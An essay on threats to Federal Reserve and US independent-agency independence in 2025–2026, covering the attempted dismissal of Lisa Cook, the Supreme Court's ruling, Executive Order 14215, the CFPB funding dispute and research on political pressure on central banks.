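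The governors share control of interest rates with the Fed's 12 regional banks, which belong to the commercial banks of each region. The committee that sets rates has 12 votes, seven for the governors and five for presidents of regional banks, whom the US president does not appoint. A US president would need seven votes to dictate interest rates, so six loyal governors would not be enough. But the board approves the appointment of regional bank presidents, and four loyal governors, a majority of the board, could use that power to change the rest of the committee over time.

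The chair of the board, whom the president selects for a four-year term, speaks for the Fed and leads the rate-setting committee but has only one vote.

### The campaign for lower rates

Trump began his second term demanding lower interest rates. He blamed the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, whom he had chosen in 2017. In April 2025 he wrote that Powell's "termination cannot come fast enough". On 21 April, when he renewed the attack, the S&P 500 fell by 2.4%, although his new tariffs were also worrying investors. The next day he said he had no intention of firing Powell.

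When a governor resigned early that summer, Trump nominated Stephen Miran, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Senate confirmed him in September by 48 votes to 47. Miran took unpaid leave from the White House instead of resigning, so he voted on interest rates while he could still expect to return to working for the president. For-cause protection does not prevent this kind of dependence. At his first meeting, Miran voted to cut rates by half a percentage point, while the other 11 members voted for a quarter.

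Trump had meanwhile tried to create another vacancy by removing Cook, whom President Joe Biden had appointed in 2022 and reappointed in 2023 for a term ending in 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes as her principal residence to get cheaper loans. Less than 30 minutes later, Trump called on her to resign. On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal, the first a president had ever sent to a Fed governor.

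Cook denies fraud, and prosecutors have not charged her. KSAT's *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026) reports that her lawyers call the claim about one of the homes an "inadvertent error" and say she described the property as a vacation home in other documents. She sued, and on 9 September a district judge ordered the Fed to keep her in office while the case continued.

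Powell then became the target of a criminal investigation. On 11 January 2026, ten days before the Supreme Court was due to hear Cook's case, he disclosed in a video statement that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened to indict him. The stated subject was his testimony to the Senate about the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings, but Powell said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set interest rates as the president wished.

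The heads of several foreign central banks, including the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, published a joint statement of "full solidarity" with Powell. The statement had no legal force. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said he would oppose every nominee to the Fed until the investigation was resolved. Republicans outnumbered Democrats by only 13 to 11 on the committee that considers these nominees, so his vote alone could produce a tie. Trump needed the Senate's consent to replace Powell as chairman that spring, so Tillis's threat gave the White House a practical reason to want the investigation over.

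The Justice Department closed its investigation of Powell without charging him. In September an independent watchdog rejected the allegation of financial misconduct, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, had succeeded Powell as chairman in May. Powell's term as governor was separate from his term as chairman, so he could stay on the board, and his replacement as chairman did not open a seat for Trump to fill.

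Share prices did not reliably reflect how serious each attack was. They had fallen sharply over a threat that Trump withdrew within a day, but they rose slightly on the first trading day after he dismissed Cook, and again after Powell disclosed the investigation. Investors may have expected judges or senators to stop the dismissal and the investigation, or welcomed the prospect of lower interest rates. Because markets stayed calm, Trump had one less reason to stop.

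### Why the Court kept Cook in office

The Supreme Court had kept Slaughter and other dismissed commissioners out of office while they sued. In Cook's case, it deferred the government's request until after the hearing in January 2026 and did not rule until June. Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent that this had stalled the case in the lower courts for nine months. The delay helped Cook, who kept her vote throughout.

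The government did not dispute that Congress could protect Fed governors from dismissal, but argued that the protection was very weak. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), thought that accepting any one of the government's three main arguments would have let a president dismiss governors at will.

The government first claimed that only the president could judge whether there was cause. Roberts agreed that only the president, or Congress through impeachment, can decide to dismiss a governor, but he held that courts can review the president's decision. The government had conceded that a court could step in if a president gave no cause at all, but a judge cannot tell whether a president has given a cause without deciding what counts as one.

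The two sides also disagreed about what "cause" means. The government said it covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, except a disagreement over policy. Cook's lawyers wanted to limit it to inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for office, the grounds found in other statutes of the time. None of these grounds would cover a private mortgage taken out before she joined the Fed.

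Roberts rejected both definitions and set "a substantial threshold". A court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. It should also ask whether the stated reason shows the governor is unfit or the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. Roberts thought that without such limits, any misstep, past or present, could serve as a pretext, and governors would know this when they voted. The EU's Court of Justice had made almost the same argument about Hungary's data protection supervisor in 2014.

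The government's last main argument was that a court could not keep a governor in office during a lawsuit and could only award back pay afterwards. The majority replied that judges had long protected office-holders while a dispute over their office continued. Without that protection, a president could remove a governor for a very long time without a substantial reason, even if he eventually lost the case.

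The majority ruled more narrowly that Trump had not given Cook proper notice or a chance to respond. The Court had said in 1901 and 1903 that an officer with a fixed term must have both before being dismissed. Congress created the Fed ten years after the second ruling, and Roberts assumed that it had done so with this rule in mind. The government said that Trump's first social media post about Cook, which told her to resign and linked to a news article, was sufficient notice. Roberts held that she was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so.

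An exchange of documents could satisfy these requirements, and Cook had no right to a trial or a meeting with the president. But the majority treated her dismissal as void from the start because it did not meet even these requirements, so she had never lawfully lost her seat.

### The exception for central banks

Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the for-cause rule was itself unconstitutional, an argument the government had chosen not to make. Roberts responded with a short history of American central banking.

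During the War of Independence, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. In 1781 it turned to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. Congress founded the First Bank of the United States on similar lines in 1791, after Alexander Hamilton warned that even a suspicion of political control would damage the bank's credit. The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the framers of the Constitution had wanted monetary policy kept away from politicians, and that the Fed continues this tradition.

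President Andrew Jackson led an early populist attack on an insulated body, the Second Bank. He called it a "hydra of corruption", and in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter. He argued that the bank favoured people who were already wealthy and powerful, while farmers, mechanics and labourers paid for it. He then won re-election easily. He did not need to dismiss the 20 directors the shareholders had chosen, because the bank's charter would expire unless a new law extended it. The Fed does not have this weakness, because a president could not abolish it without Congress.

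The comparison with the early banks has two flaws. Their independence came mainly from shareholders, who chose most of the directors, whereas the president nominates all seven Fed governors. The Fed also has much more power over other companies, since it writes and enforces rules for private banks. That is the kind of power that made the FTC executive under *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas argued that the early banks had not regulated anybody. Roberts cited historians who describe them as a check on state-chartered banks, and said that the tradition could change.

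Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, and she found the two rulings hard to reconcile. On the same day, the Court held that every agency carrying out a law against private parties must answer to the president and made an exception for one such agency, the Fed. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. She also asked whether every regulatory power the Fed now has is connected with monetary policy, and whether history might justify exceptions for other agencies.

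Roberts gave only a partial answer, in a footnote to his opinion. He wrote that the ruling covers the Fed's present structure and enforcement powers, and does not suggest that Congress could give it new regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy. Congress therefore probably cannot protect another regulator, including one for AI systems, by moving it inside the Fed. Roberts did not answer Barrett's first point, because he accepted the Fed's existing powers over private banks without checking whether each one is linked to monetary policy.

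Barrett objected most strongly to the Court deciding the constitutional question at all, since neither side had argued it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who voted with the majority in both cases, saw no good reason to leave the Fed's status unsettled after *Slaughter*. He worried that if the Court announced the general rule and said nothing about the Fed, investors and governors would have to guess whether the next president could dismiss the whole board. Barrett's criticism of the reasoning is still a good one, and it makes the Fed's exception less secure. The exception has a majority of one, and that majority spent only a few paragraphs on the constitutional argument.

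### What the ruling left open

The Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud, or whether such fraud would give Trump cause to dismiss her. The mortgage documents were not in the record. The Court also left the exact meaning of "cause" to later cases. In another footnote, Roberts wrote that the lower court's order did not stop the president from "trying again" once he had given Cook notice and a chance to respond.

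Barrett doubted this reading of the order. The order barred Trump from removing Cook on the grounds stated in his letter, which were mortgage fraud, so on Barrett's reading he could not dismiss Cook for it even after a full trial. But the majority's reading now governs the case, and it makes fairly clear what Trump would have to do in a second attempt.

The ruling also weakened one of Cook's better defences. The district judge had held that only a governor's conduct in office could be cause for removal, which would have decided the case in her favour. Cook had argued for much the same result from a list of permitted grounds, but the majority rejected that list, and Alito read its opinion as agreeing with him that the judge was wrong. So conduct before taking office can probably count if it is serious enough and sufficiently connected with a governor's work.

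The White House can reasonably argue for such a connection, because the Fed supervises banks that issue mortgages, and a governor who had lied to a lender would be an awkward person to oversee them. But Trump demanded Cook's resignation within half an hour of a public accusation, before she had answered it, and he had been pressing for lower rates for months. *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'*, a Talking Points Memo article, reports that Pulte has also used mortgage records against other people whom Trump regards as enemies. The outlet is openly hostile to the administration, but such a pattern would be relevant in court because Roberts wrote that judges need not be naive about a president's reasons.

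### The committee of inquiry

On 20 July the two sides asked the appeals court to send the case back to the district judge, according to Raw Story's *Trump abandons appeal after Supreme Court smackdown over efforts to fire Fed* (2026). In August the White House began a second attempt by notifying Cook that Trump was "considering" her removal, as Law360's *Trump Renews Bid To Oust Fed's Cook Over Mortgage Claims* reports.

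On 7 October Trump signed a memorandum, which the White House published as *Establishment of a Committee of Inquiry to Investigate Allegations of False Statements* (2026). President William Howard Taft had also convened a "committee of inquiry" before dismissing two customs officials for cause, and Roberts had cited it in his opinion as an example of more process than the law requires.

All three members of Trump's committee owe their current posts to him. Kevin Hassett is his chief economic adviser, Andrea Lucas chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Keith Sonderling is acting director of the Office of Government Ethics and Trump's choice for labour secretary. The memorandum ordered a closed hearing of up to four hours at the White House on 5 November, two days after the congressional elections. Cook could present arguments, documents and written witness statements, and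 Justice Department staff could question her, according to CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud by Fed Governor*. The committee would then tell Trump whether he had cause to dismiss her.

Cook's lawyers at first said she welcomed the chance to clear her name, though they doubted that the hearing would be genuine. On 13 October one of them, Abbe Lowell, wrote that Cook would be in Europe on the hearing date and unavailable until after the Fed's meeting on 8 and 9 December. He also objected that Hassett had already said the president had cause to dismiss her, according to The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reports that her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" but did not rule out that she would appear.

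The administration moved the hearing to 14 December. It warned in a letter of 3 November that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if Cook stayed away. Her representatives first wanted the White House to settle questions about the committee's neutrality, the disclosure of its evidence and other people's roles in the process (Saphir, Erickson and Hunnicutt, *Lawyer for Fed's Cook seeks clarity ahead of any White House hearing*). On 17 November Lowell released a letter refusing to take part. He called the committee a façade for "a predetermined decision" and said Cook had a duty to the Fed not to join a process that would undermine its independence (Los Angeles Times, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*).

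Cook's refusal to attend carries a legal risk. The Supreme Court's minimum requirements were an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. It did not list neutral judges among them. If the White House meets those requirements and Cook does not respond, the government will say she gave up her chance to do so. A written statement would reduce this risk without requiring her to answer questions from Justice Department lawyers. Attending would give prosecutors a transcript to study and make a panel of the president's appointees look more like a court.

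The hearing can at most fix the fault that decided the first case. It does not show that the mortgage allegation is serious enough to count as cause, or that it is Trump's real reason. If Trump dismisses Cook again, she can go back to the district court and ask to stay in office while it decides. She would have to persuade the judge that the second dismissal was probably unlawful too. This time the dispute would most likely be about cause, where the law is much less settled.

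Her original lawsuit has made little progress. The district judge, Jia Cobb, had given the two sides until 6 November to propose how it should continue. That day, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026), they asked her to put it on hold and told her they were still discussing the committee's procedure. No court had ruled on the mortgage allegation by the time Cook refused to attend.

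### Interest rates under Trump's own chairman

On 16 September 2026, the Fed voted unanimously to raise interest rates. Warsh, who had been chairman for about four months, had indicated in August that higher rates were likely. KSAT reports that Trump and some of his advisers blamed the rest of the committee for forcing the rise. According to The Straits Times, Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, wrote that Trump seemed to think a hostile board had left Warsh little choice. Guha expected the new inquiry to be counterproductive for a president who wanted lower rates.

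Dismissing Cook would not have changed the September decision. If a Trump loyalist had held her seat and voted against the rise, it would still have passed by 11 votes to one. It would not have changed the October decision to leave rates unchanged either. Cook was one of only two members who voted for another increase, so her replacement could at most have enlarged the majority. Her removal would matter more for the balance of the board over several years and for what the other governors learned from it.

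The September rise is weaker evidence for legal protection because Warsh supported it, so it may reflect his own view of the economy more than any rule that shielded him. Still, nobody lost a job over it. In Turkey in 2021, Erdoğan dismissed the central bank governor two days after a rate rise without giving a reason. Trump could not lawfully do that to Warsh or any other Fed governor, and he had no power to dismiss the regional bank presidents who voted with them.

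Cook's October vote is better evidence. According to The Straits Times, she had always voted with the majority before then. About three weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, she dissented in favour of higher rates, the opposite of what he wanted. The threat had not made her compliant, perhaps because she was confident that the courts would protect her, or perhaps because she thought that rates were too low.

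Other governors might respond differently. Cook has spent more than a year fighting an accusation that Pulte made in one letter, and winning in the Supreme Court did not end the fight. Future nominees must expect that officials may search their private records if they vote against the president, and some good candidates may decline the job for that reason.

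## How executives control independent agencies without dismissing anyone

For-cause protection stops a president from ending an official's term over a disagreement, but it does not stop the White House from reviewing the official's draft rules, deciding how the agency must interpret its statute, or limiting its spending. A government can also cut an agency's staff or leave its seats empty, and most of these methods require no new law.

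In February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order extending White House control over nearly all independent regulators. The same month, his administration began trying to shut down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) without waiting for Congress to abolish it. Congress had created the bureau in 2010 to enforce the laws that protect borrowers and savers.

### What makes an agency independent

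Lawyers usually call an American agency independent if the president can dismiss its heads only for cause. Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz tested that definition in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (2013) by comparing agencies on seven features, including fixed terms, party balance and control over their own lawsuits. No feature, not even for-cause protection, was common to every agency called independent, and many executive agencies had some of the seven. They argued that agencies lie on a scale of independence, and that a president may direct any of them except where a statute forbids it.

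Jennifer Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015) placed 321 federal agencies on such a scale using 50 structural features. Her statistical model had one dimension for limits on whom politicians can appoint to run an agency and another for limits on their power to review its policies. An agency can be strong on one and weak on the other, so rules that protect commissioners' jobs may do little to protect their regulations.

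Adrian Vermeule's *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013) gave more weight to unwritten rules than to statutory protection from dismissal. In his account, presidents spared members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose statute has no for-cause rule, because dismissing one would damage them politically. Other agencies had for-cause protection but still depended heavily on the White House, Congress or interest groups. Courts do not normally enforce such conventions, so they last only while presidents fear the political consequences of breaking them.

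### Executive Order 14215

Under one such convention, the White House did not review independent regulators' draft rules. Since 1993, an order by President Bill Clinton has required ordinary departments to send their significant drafts to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, before publishing them. The order exempted independent regulators, and Clinton's successors kept the exemption.

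Trump ended it on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, 2025). The order covers the agencies that a federal paperwork law lists as independent regulators, including the FTC, the FCC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the CFPB. Its review of draft rules also extends to the Federal Election Commission. Insurance Journal (2025) put the total at 20 or more bodies.

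The order has five main requirements:

- Agencies must submit significant draft rules to OIRA before publication.
- The budget director sets performance standards for agency heads and reports to the president on how well they meet them.
- The budget director reviews agencies' spending and may bar them from spending appropriated money on particular activities, as far as the law allows.
- Chairs must consult the White House regularly and send it their strategic plans for clearance, and each agency must create a post of White House liaison.
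- Employees must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law, including in regulations and in court, unless one of the two authorises a different position.

The order applies to the Fed board's supervision and regulation of financial institutions, but not to monetary policy. OIRA can therefore review a draft rule on how much capital banks must hold, but not an interest rate decision. Some decisions are hard to classify, since a capital rule also affects how much banks lend, and the order contains no procedure for settling such cases.

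The Supreme Court did not divide the Fed in this way when it ruled on Lisa Cook's dismissal. A governor's protection covers her whole job, including bank regulation. But the White House can still hold up a banking rule she supports without removing her. It is also unsettled whether a president could treat a governor's refusal to submit such a rule as cause for dismissal.

### White House review of draft rules

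In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, gave agencies four days to begin full compliance. Under the guidance, an agency first lists the rules and guidance documents it plans to issue, and OIRA normally decides within ten working days which are significant. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it raises new legal or policy issues arising from the president's priorities. The second criterion could describe almost any rule the White House cares about.

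The agency then submits a finished draft, and OIRA circulates it to other agencies and White House offices, usually for up to 90 days. They check whether the draft is lawful, whether its cost-benefit analysis is sound, and whether it fits the president's priorities. OIRA can return the draft for reconsideration on any of these grounds. The agency may not publish a significant rule until the review ends, and it may not change the rule's substance between then and publication.

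This procedure suits a department with one head better than a commission whose members vote. Communications Daily's *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (2025) noted that FCC commissioners sometimes edit a text before adopting it, and that nobody had explained how this would work with a review that forbids later changes. Clark answered that a commission should adopt any changes arising from the review in a single vote at the end. If the chair has already agreed on the text with OIRA, the other members can do little more than accept or reject it.

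The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now has to ask OIRA whether its safety rules and guidance are significant. McGuire's tracker for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance follows how this process affects how long the rules take. A president who would prefer no rule can benefit from delay alone.

Congress could exempt an agency from review or let the agency's members overrule the reviewer. Under the same paperwork law, an independent commission can already override the budget office by majority vote if the office rejects a form or survey the commission wants to use. That defence is weaker since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president can now dismiss most commissioners who vote to override the office.

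### The legal opinion on the CFPB's funding

The CFPB's director has had no for-cause protection since 2020, but the bureau kept another safeguard, funding from outside the annual budget. Each quarter the Fed "shall transfer" to the bureau, from the Fed's "combined earnings", whatever amount the bureau's director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap. This protects the bureau from a Congress that wants to defund it, but it depends on the director asking for the money.

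Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, took over as acting director in February 2025. He wrote on X that the bureau's balance of $711.6 million was excessive and that the "spigot" was "now being turned off", according to Payments Dive. He later asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch, whether the bureau could lawfully draw money from the Fed at all.

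In its reply, *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), the Office of Legal Counsel held that "earnings" means profits. The Fed made a profit every year from 1915 to 2021, but from 2022 it paid out more than it took in, with a net interest loss of just over $68 billion in 2024. On this reading, the Fed had nothing to transfer to the bureau, which would have to ask Congress for money. The CFPB (2025) told a court that the opinion bound it and that it could not lawfully request funds from the Fed.

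The bureau had argued the opposite in 2024, when companies it was suing claimed that its funding was unlawful. Both readings have some support. Dictionaries often define earnings as what remains after costs, and Congress used the word "revenues" elsewhere in the same act. But Congress also wrote "net earnings" in the Federal Reserve Act when it meant an amount after deductions, and it wanted the bureau to have stable funding after the financial crisis. Under the new reading, the bureau would lose its funding whenever the Fed raised interest rates far enough to make a loss.

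Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the opinion on 30 December 2025 in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025). She had already ordered the administration to keep the bureau running while the case continued, and found that refusing to request money would make that order impossible to obey. She did not accept that a legal memorandum had caused the shortfall, which she called "the intended result of the defendants' own actions". Vought had requested the memorandum himself. Former Fed officials had also told her that the Fed might have returned to profit, which would mean it had earnings even under the Justice Department's definition.

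Two more district judges reached the same conclusion in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* (2026). One of them, Ann Aiken in Oregon, noted that the opinion deducted only the Fed's interest costs, not all its expenses. Her ruling of 25 September was the first to find that the refusal violated the Constitution's separation of powers, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

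Courts outside the executive branch can therefore protect an agency from a binding legal opinion, but only if somebody sues. The bureau could not, because its acting director supported the opinion, so a staff union, consumer groups and 22 states brought the cases instead. If an agency's decisions affected people too diffusely to give anyone a right to sue, no outsider could bring such a case.

### Money, staff and the acting director

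On 9 January 2026 Vought requested $145 million for the CFPB for the quarter ending in March, but said he disagreed with the ruling. The Fed paid within a week, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Receives Funding For Continued Operations* (2026). The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026) reports that this was a bit more than half of what the bureau had previously needed for a quarter, and that the bureau had stopped examining banks. The statute sets a maximum but no minimum, so a judge can order a director to request money much more easily than she can tell him how much his agency needs.

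The executive can control agencies that rely on annual appropriations more directly. The budget office divides their money into portions, called apportionments, which they may not exceed. Executive Order 14215 directs the office to adjust these portions by activity or project to advance the president's priorities. A commission could have enough money overall but none for one kind of investigation. Clark's guidance left the details of this provision for later. Congress can defend an agency by writing the purpose and amount of its spending into law, or by giving the agency its own income, though the CFPB's experience suggests that Congress should also set a minimum for that income.

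Vought had also tried to stop the bureau's work within days of taking over, telling employees on 10 February 2025 to "stand down from performing any work task". Jackson blocked the shutdown on 28 March. When the appeals court partly suspended her order in April, the bureau's leaders immediately began to lay off more than 1,400 people, but the courts stopped them again.

In March 2026 the bureau asked the appeals court to let it cut its staff from 1,174 to 556, according to Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). The first figure means that at least 200 people had already left while the courts were blocking the mass layoffs. On 19 June the D.C. Circuit refused to allow immediate cuts and sent the new plan to Jackson (*NTEU v. Vought*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) explains that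 the order did not decide how far a president can shrink an agency without Congress. A statute that lists an agency's duties gives judges something to enforce, and Jackson relied on the bureau's duties throughout.

All this happened under an acting director, Vought, whom the Senate had not confirmed for the post. Federal law normally limits acting service to 210 days, or 300 at the start of a presidency, but an acting official can stay longer while a nomination is pending. The National Law Review's *CFPB Says its Funding Structure is Unconstitutional* (2025) reports that the president had nominated a director by February 2025 and nominated another in November. Vought was still acting director in September 2026. The executive order requires the bureau's head to consult the budget director, and Vought held both positions.

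Commissions have an advantage here because the law on acting appointments does not let a president fill their seats temporarily, but he can leave the seats empty.

### A board without a quorum

The Merit Systems Protection Board, the appeal board for civil servants, has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. In January 2017, one of its two remaining members resigned, so it could no longer decide cases.

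The remaining member, Mark Robbins, stayed until the law required him to leave at the end of February 2019. The board then had no members for three years. Its administrative judges kept deciding appeals at the first stage, but when an employee or agency asked the board to review a decision, the request had to wait. The Senate never confirmed Trump's nominees, and it did not confirm President Biden's until March 2022. By then the board had lacked a quorum for a little over five years, and about 3,800 cases were waiting.

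No president dismissed anyone to cause this. The White House was slow to nominate members and the Senate did not confirm them, so responsibility is hard to assign and each could blame the other. The United States had used a similar method against the WTO's Appellate Body, where it could block new members on its own. The effect on the civil servants was much the same as if Congress had removed the board's jurisdiction, except that no legislator had to vote for it.

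A statute can reduce the danger by explicitly letting members stay until their successors arrive, or by explicitly letting a smaller group act when seats are empty. When the National Labor Relations Board fell to two members in 2008, it relied on an earlier delegation of its powers and decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the law had required three members all along. But if a statute lowers the quorum, two members from one party could make decisions meant for a balanced board.

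### The chair and the agency's lawsuits

On most commissions, the president can choose the chair from among the sitting members without a new Senate vote. The chair usually sets the agenda and directs the staff, and the executive order's consultation duties apply only to the chair. The FCC chairman did not need a vote from his colleagues to threaten broadcasters in September 2025, an episode Justice Gorsuch mentioned in *Slaughter*. Congress could let the members elect their own chair, as the judges of Hungary's Constitutional Court once again do, or give the chair a fixed term.

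Control of lawsuits matters because a regulator that cannot go to court has little power over a company that resists. Many agencies need the Justice Department to represent them, and the executive order forbids any agency to argue a legal position that the president or attorney general has rejected. An agency's own head can also drop a case. The CFPB sued the lender Populus Financial in 2022 and was still defending the suit in August 2024. On 30 April 2025, under Vought, it dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again.

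New agency heads often drop their predecessors' cases for ordinary reasons, so one dropped case does not show that the White House ordered it. The best protection is a second enforcer that the president cannot direct, such as the state attorneys general, who can also sue under the law that created the CFPB.

### The case for presidential direction

The administration has a reasonable case for much of this. Several regulators can have power over the same company, and they may impose conflicting duties if nobody compares their drafts. OIRA had done this work for ordinary departments for decades under presidents of both parties. Independent commissions could issue rules that cost the economy hundreds of millions of dollars a year before any outside official had checked their estimates. Voters also choose a president partly for his economic policies, and they may fairly object if regulators he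 cannot direct pursue different ones.

These arguments support some methods far better than others. An office can check a commission's arithmetic and publish its objections without being able to block the rule. A president can coordinate agencies without leaving a board short of a quorum, which saves only two or three members' salaries and keeps thousands of cases waiting. An election entitles a president to change an agency's priorities within the law, but not to repeal the law that created it. The government told Jackson that the changes at the CFPB were a normal realignment of priorities, but she found that the administration did not intend to operate the bureau at all.

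### What the public can see

| Method | What becomes public | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Review of draft rules | The rule's title, the dates and the outcome, and on request the first draft after publication | Most comments from the White House and other agencies |
| Binding legal opinions | Opinions that the Justice Department chooses to publish | Unpublished and informal advice |
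| Limits on spending | The apportionments, which the budget office must post online | Talks with the chair about what to fund |
| Staff cuts | Formal plans and notices of dismissal | Pressure on individuals to resign |
| Empty seats | The vacancy | The reason nobody has filled it |
| Acting appointments | The official's name and other posts | Any promise made in return |
| Choice of chair | The appointment | The chair's regular consultations with the White House |
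| Control of lawsuits | Court filings and dropped cases | Cases the agency never brought |

Some of the secrecy is deliberate. A 1976 law requires commissions to deliberate in public when enough members are present to make a decision. Clark's guidance notes that exchanges between OIRA and a commission's chair or staff don't count as such meetings. It recommends a single vote at the end to avoid revealing confidential parts of the review. Commissioners can now settle a rule's content through the chair, where they once had to debate it in public.

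The missing records matter in court because judges need evidence of a decision before they can review it. The CFPB's staff had unusually good evidence. Vought had ordered the work stoppage by email, and he said in an October 2025 interview that he wanted to close the bureau within two or three months. Jackson opened her ruling with that remark. The bureau's chief operating officer first swore that its new leaders were complying with their legal duties, then admitted that he had spoken of the "closure of the agency". If Vought had let the bureau's work decline gradually and kept his intentions to himself, its staff would have had much less evidence to show a judge.

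## Why central banks have defenders that an AI value authority might lack

A president can hold up an agency's rules or leave its seats empty even when the law protects its members, so an agency also needs outside defenders who will deter such tactics. Central banks have four groups of potential defenders. Investors can sell a country's bonds and currency within minutes. Banks and other lenders lose money when inflation rises unexpectedly. Foreign central banks, international lenders and treaties can add to the consequences of an attack. Voters and legislators who remember high inflation may punish a government that risks causing it again.

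The business school IESE points out that politicians also have a selfish reason to keep a central bank independent, because they can blame it in a recession. It reports that 62% of central bank governors see no threat to their independence, but only 13% of economists agree.

### How often governments press central banks

These defenders do not deter every attempt. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used country reports from 2010 to 2018 to code whether 118 central banks faced political pressure and whether they resisted or gave in. About 10% faced pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen monetary policy. Banks with high legal independence also faced it frequently. In an earlier version, which she summarized on Econbrowser under the same title, 39% had faced pressure at least once since 2010. In a 2025 survey, around 15% of central banks reported pressure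 or other concerns about their independence, according to Central Banking's *Some central banks report pressure to change monetary policy*.

The link Binder found between pressure and higher inflation doesn't prove that one caused the other, since a government may press its central bank harder when the economy is already in trouble. Her sources also miss private pressure and cases where a governor cuts rates before anyone asks.

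To study whether financial markets restrain governments, the political scientists Michael Gavin and Mark Manger used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analysts' reports on public pressure on central banks. Populist politicians were more likely than others to press the bank, unless financial markets deterred them, and more likely to get lower interest rates. The most populist governments could get rates lowered by 0.3 percentage points, slightly more than one ordinary US rate cut, according to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*. The effect of markets is good evidence that investors can deter a government, but it also implies that a central bank has a weaker defence in a country less exposed to them.

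It is less clear whether populists also weaken central banks' legal independence. *Populism and Central Bank Independence* (Thies, 2022) concluded that contemporary populism is not a direct threat, although left-wing populism may reduce legal independence. The decline in legal independence that Scheurer and colleagues found appears only within countries over time, and countries with more populism on average did not have weaker central bank laws. Findings may therefore differ partly because of whether a study compares countries or follows each one over time. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites a count in which reforms after 2016 strengthened legal independence in 35 cases and weakened it in seven.

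### Investors

Investors can punish a government without organising or waiting for an election. Suppose a government has sold a ten-year bond that pays 3% a year. If investors start to expect more inflation and demand 4%, the bond's price falls by about 8% at once, and the government has to pay the extra percentage point on new borrowing. A finance minister who gives a careless speech can see borrowing costs rise the same afternoon.

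President Trump's tweets let researchers test how investors react to an attack on a central bank. In *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2019) collected his tweets between June 2015 and January 2021 that called on the Fed to loosen policy. They measured the effect of each tweet with futures, contracts whose price depends on the Fed's interest rate in a later month. For each tweet, they compared the price six seconds before with the price five minutes after, and they excluded tweets that coincided with related news. If investors had thought the Fed was immune to pressure, the price should not have moved.

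The expected interest rate fell by an average of 0.0026 percentage points per tweet over five minutes. If investors are choosing between no change and a cut of 0.25 points, that equals a 1% increase in the probability of a cut (0.0026 ÷ 0.25). Over a full day, the average fall was about eight times larger, equal to an 8.6% increase. Contracts that expired before the Fed's next meeting did not move, which suggests that investors were reacting to what they thought the Fed would do. The five-minute result is more reliable because other news can affect prices over a day.

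However, investors mostly rewarded the president. Share prices rose within minutes of the tweets, and yields on long-term government bonds fell, which makes borrowing cheaper for the government. In a discussion-paper version, Bianchi and colleagues also reported a rise in the inflation rate implied by bond prices and in measures linked to financial instability, so investors saw some danger. But Trump could conclude from the stock market that his attacks were working.

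Investors care about a central bank's independence only as far as it affects the inflation and interest rates they expect. When inflation is low, a rate cut looks like good news to them even if a president has demanded it. They may also stay calm because they expect judges to stop him, as some investors may have done when Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook. The courts then have to protect the bank without much help from the markets. In Turkey, investors did impose a heavy cost, but too late to protect the bank.

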